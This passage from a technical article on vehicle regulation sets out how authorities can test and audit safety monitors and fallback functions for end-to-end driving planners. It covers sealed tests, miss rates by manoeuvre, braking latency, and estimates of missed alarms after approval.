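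The monitor can also fail, so testers should stop it, freeze its score and delay its messages while the car is driving. Suppose a monitor freezes once every 1,000 hours, and only the check at the next start-up detects the freeze. With ten-hour shifts, the monitor is not working for about five hours each time, or 0.5% of driving time. It misses every planner failure in those hours, so this fault alone uses up half of a 1% limit on missed failures.

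### Sealed tests and split results

Developers can pass a test by trying many versions of a monitor, even if none of them is good enough. Suppose each version misses 5% of failures. A single version then has a 4.8% chance of catching all 59 failures in a test. If developers try 20 versions with independent results, the chance that at least one catches all 59 is 63%. Similar versions make similar mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but the successful version would still look better than it is.

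A sealed test reduces this problem. It could work like this:

1. The authority and the applicant agree on the definition of failure, the categories and the limits.
2. The applicant submits a fixed version of the planner and monitor, including the alarm threshold.
3. The assessor runs the test once, on scenarios that the applicant has never seen.
4. The applicant receives the results for each category. If it needs details of individual scenarios to correct a fault, the assessor replaces those scenarios before the next test.

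Recorded drives are awkward for this purpose because manufacturers mount different cameras in different places. An end-to-end planner may perform badly on another car's recordings for that reason alone. The assessor can instead keep secret instructions for staging scenes, such as where a pedestrian dummy stands, what it wears and when it steps out, and stage them for each car on a track or in a credible simulator.

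The results also need splitting by manoeuvre and road type. In this invented example, a monitor misses 20 of 400 independent failures, or 5%:

| Manoeuvre and road type | Failures | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight ahead, city street** | 240 | 6 | 2.5% |
| **Bend or turn with priority, city street** | 80 | 6 | 7.5% |
| **Lane keeping or lane change, motorway** | 68 | 3 | 4.4% |
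| **Turn across oncoming traffic, city street** | 12 | 5 | 41.7% |

Twelve failures are too few for a precise estimate, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 15%, is three times the overall rate. The authority could exclude turns across traffic from the ODD until the applicant has improved the monitor and collected more cases. The applicant must not choose the categories after seeing the results, since it could then merge these turns with all other turns and report a miss rate of 12%.

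False alarms should also be reported separately for each driving setting. A monitor that rarely stops the car needlessly on motorways may do so often at roadworks, where such stops are particularly disruptive.

### A paired test of the latents

The paired test measures the latents' incremental value by comparing monitors with and without them on the same failures. The applicant sets both thresholds so that the monitors flag the same share of harmless frames. The results for 300 independent failures might be:

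| | Caught with latents | Missed with latents |
|---|---|---|
| **Caught without latents** | 255 | 6 |
| **Missed without latents** | 18 | 21 |

Adding the latents reduces the misses from 39 to 27, or from 13% to 9%. Only the 24 failures on which the monitors disagree affect this comparison. The monitor with the latents caught 18 of them, and the monitor without them caught the other 6. If the latents made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 2% of tests. The assessor should also examine these failures. The case for using the latents would be much stronger if most of the 18 involved undetected pedestrians than if they were harmless speed errors.

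A larger network sometimes does better by luck. To check for this, the applicant can train a third monitor with latents taken from other frames chosen at random. These latents are unrelated to the scene, so this monitor should do no better than the one without latents.

An authority can require this test even for an output-only monitor, and the test doesn't require anyone to interpret the latents. If the latents reveal more serious failures than the agreed margin allows, the applicant has to add a latent monitor, provide another way to detect those failures, or restrict the ODD.

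### Testing the fallback

Testers should trigger each fallback directly, without waiting for the monitor to do it. They should test it on wet roads, in bends and with another car close behind. The Cruise case is a reason to also test with a dummy under the car.

F3269 requires designers to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. For the pedestrian, an applicant might measure these times:

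| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| **The sensor records the pedestrian** | 0.10 s |
| **The detector confirms the object in further frames** | 0.30 s |
| **The checker rejects the trajectory** | 0.01 s |
| **The command reaches the brakes** | 0.05 s |
| **The brakes reach full pressure** | 0.30 s |
| **Total** | 0.76 s |

At 10 m/s, the car travels 7.6 metres in this time and needs another 8.3 metres to stop, or 15.9 metres in all. If the pedestrian's dark clothing delays detection until they are 15 metres away, the car still hits them at about 12 km/h. A faster checker would hardly help, since the checker takes only a hundredth of a second. The manufacturer could save more time by confirming the object in fewer frames, but this would cause more false alarms.

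ASTM also warns about chattering, in which control switches rapidly between the complex software and the recovery function. A car that braked in short bursts for only half the time would need about 16.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s, instead of 8.3 metres. Requiring the score to stay low for a few seconds before the planner regains control would prevent the rapid switching.

Under F3269, the recovery function may use only assured data. The same rule makes sense for cars. A fallback that steers around the objects on the planner's list could steer towards a pedestrian missing from that list.

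The tests should record where the car comes to rest. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Canada has proposed adding examples to the UN rules (stopped in lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot) and requiring the ADS to select a safe condition as well as try to reach it. The UK has pointed out that the rules lack provisions for reactivating the ADS after a fault clears, and has suggested considering requirements for when expected remote support does not arrive. An applicant can test both situations now by clearing a fault during a fallback and by leaving a request for help unanswered.

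### Finding missed alarms after approval

A log of alarms cannot contain the alarms that the monitor failed to raise. The operator has to look for those events without using the monitor's score, and there are several ways to do this:

- The car can save data after hard braking, a sudden swerve or a jolt that suggests contact.
- Passengers, police and other road users can report dangerous driving.
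- A larger perception model can process stored sensor data later. It can use frames from after the event, when a pedestrian who was indistinct at 25 metres has become clear.
- People can review a random sample of drives in which nothing unusual was recorded.

Some of these methods could overlook the same pedestrian as the planner. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way in time, the car doesn't brake, swerve or hit anything. If the car calculates near misses from the planner's object list, it won't record one, because the pedestrian isn't on the list. Distances from separate sensors or later processing could reveal the event, but random review alone is unlikely to find it. If such an event happens once every 10,000 hours, reviewing 100 hours gives about a 1% chance of finding one.

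The operator can also estimate how many events nobody has found. The method comes from wildlife research, where biologists estimate a population from the overlap between two samples.

> **Example: Estimating missed failures**
>
> In one year, a monitor correctly flags 100 planner failures. A separate search of the stored data finds 50 failures, of which the monitor had flagged 40, or 80%. If that rate holds for all failures, there were 100 / 0.80 = 125, and the monitor missed 25. The search found 10 of these, so the other 15 remain unknown.

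The estimate assumes that the monitor and the search miss events independently. If both tend to miss pedestrians in dark clothing, the true number of missed alarms is higher than 25. The operator should therefore search with sensors or methods that differ from the monitor's.

If the manufacturer claimed a miss rate of 5% before approval, a later estimate of 20% would be a reason to reopen the case. The European Commission has proposed explicitly linking in-service findings to corrective action and a review of the approval, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A separate proposal for UN guidance, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would treat some performance problems as an unreasonable risk if they exceed expected variability. An authority can apply that test to missed alarms only if the manufacturer stated the expected rate in advance.

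Crash numbers alone would reveal such problems slowly. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, written for a future British regulator of automated vehicles in use, recommends combining lagging indicators, which record outcomes such as crashes, with leading indicators, which can warn of problems earlier.

### The Commission's study of safety indicators

The European Commission's October 2026 results cover two possible leading indicators: distance headway, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead, and time to collision, which is that distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in the data came from SHRP2, a large US study of people driving their own cars.

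GlobalAutoRegs reports AUROCs of 0.883 for distance headway and 0.832 for time to collision in separating crashes from normal driving. These results support using the two indicators to search for dangerous events, but they do not measure how well a monitor predicts planner failure.

A crash and a planner failure are different events. If another driver hits a car waiting at a red light, the data contain a crash, although a planner in that car would have done nothing wrong. If a planner overlooks a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, it has failed, but the drive may look normal. The SHRP2 data also contain no planner failures, because the drivers were human.

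The AUROCs do not show how early an indicator gives a warning. Cars are usually close to something just before they crash, so a short distance can be part of the crash itself. To save the pedestrian in the example, an alarm has to come while the pedestrian is at least 13.3 metres away. The AUROCs also do not show how well an indicator separates crashes from near-crashes, which is harder because both involve short distances.

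The two indicators can also disagree. If one car follows another at a distance of 10 metres and both drive at 20 m/s, distance headway indicates danger, but time to collision has no finite value because the gap is not closing. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out that safety metrics are difficult to compare because they rest on different assumptions about behaviour, and propose evaluating them on recorded trajectories.

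Neither indicator has a value for a pedestrian the car has not detected. Before relying on either indicator to find missed alarms, an authority should ask for a test on known planner failures, with distances measured by sensors the planner does not use.
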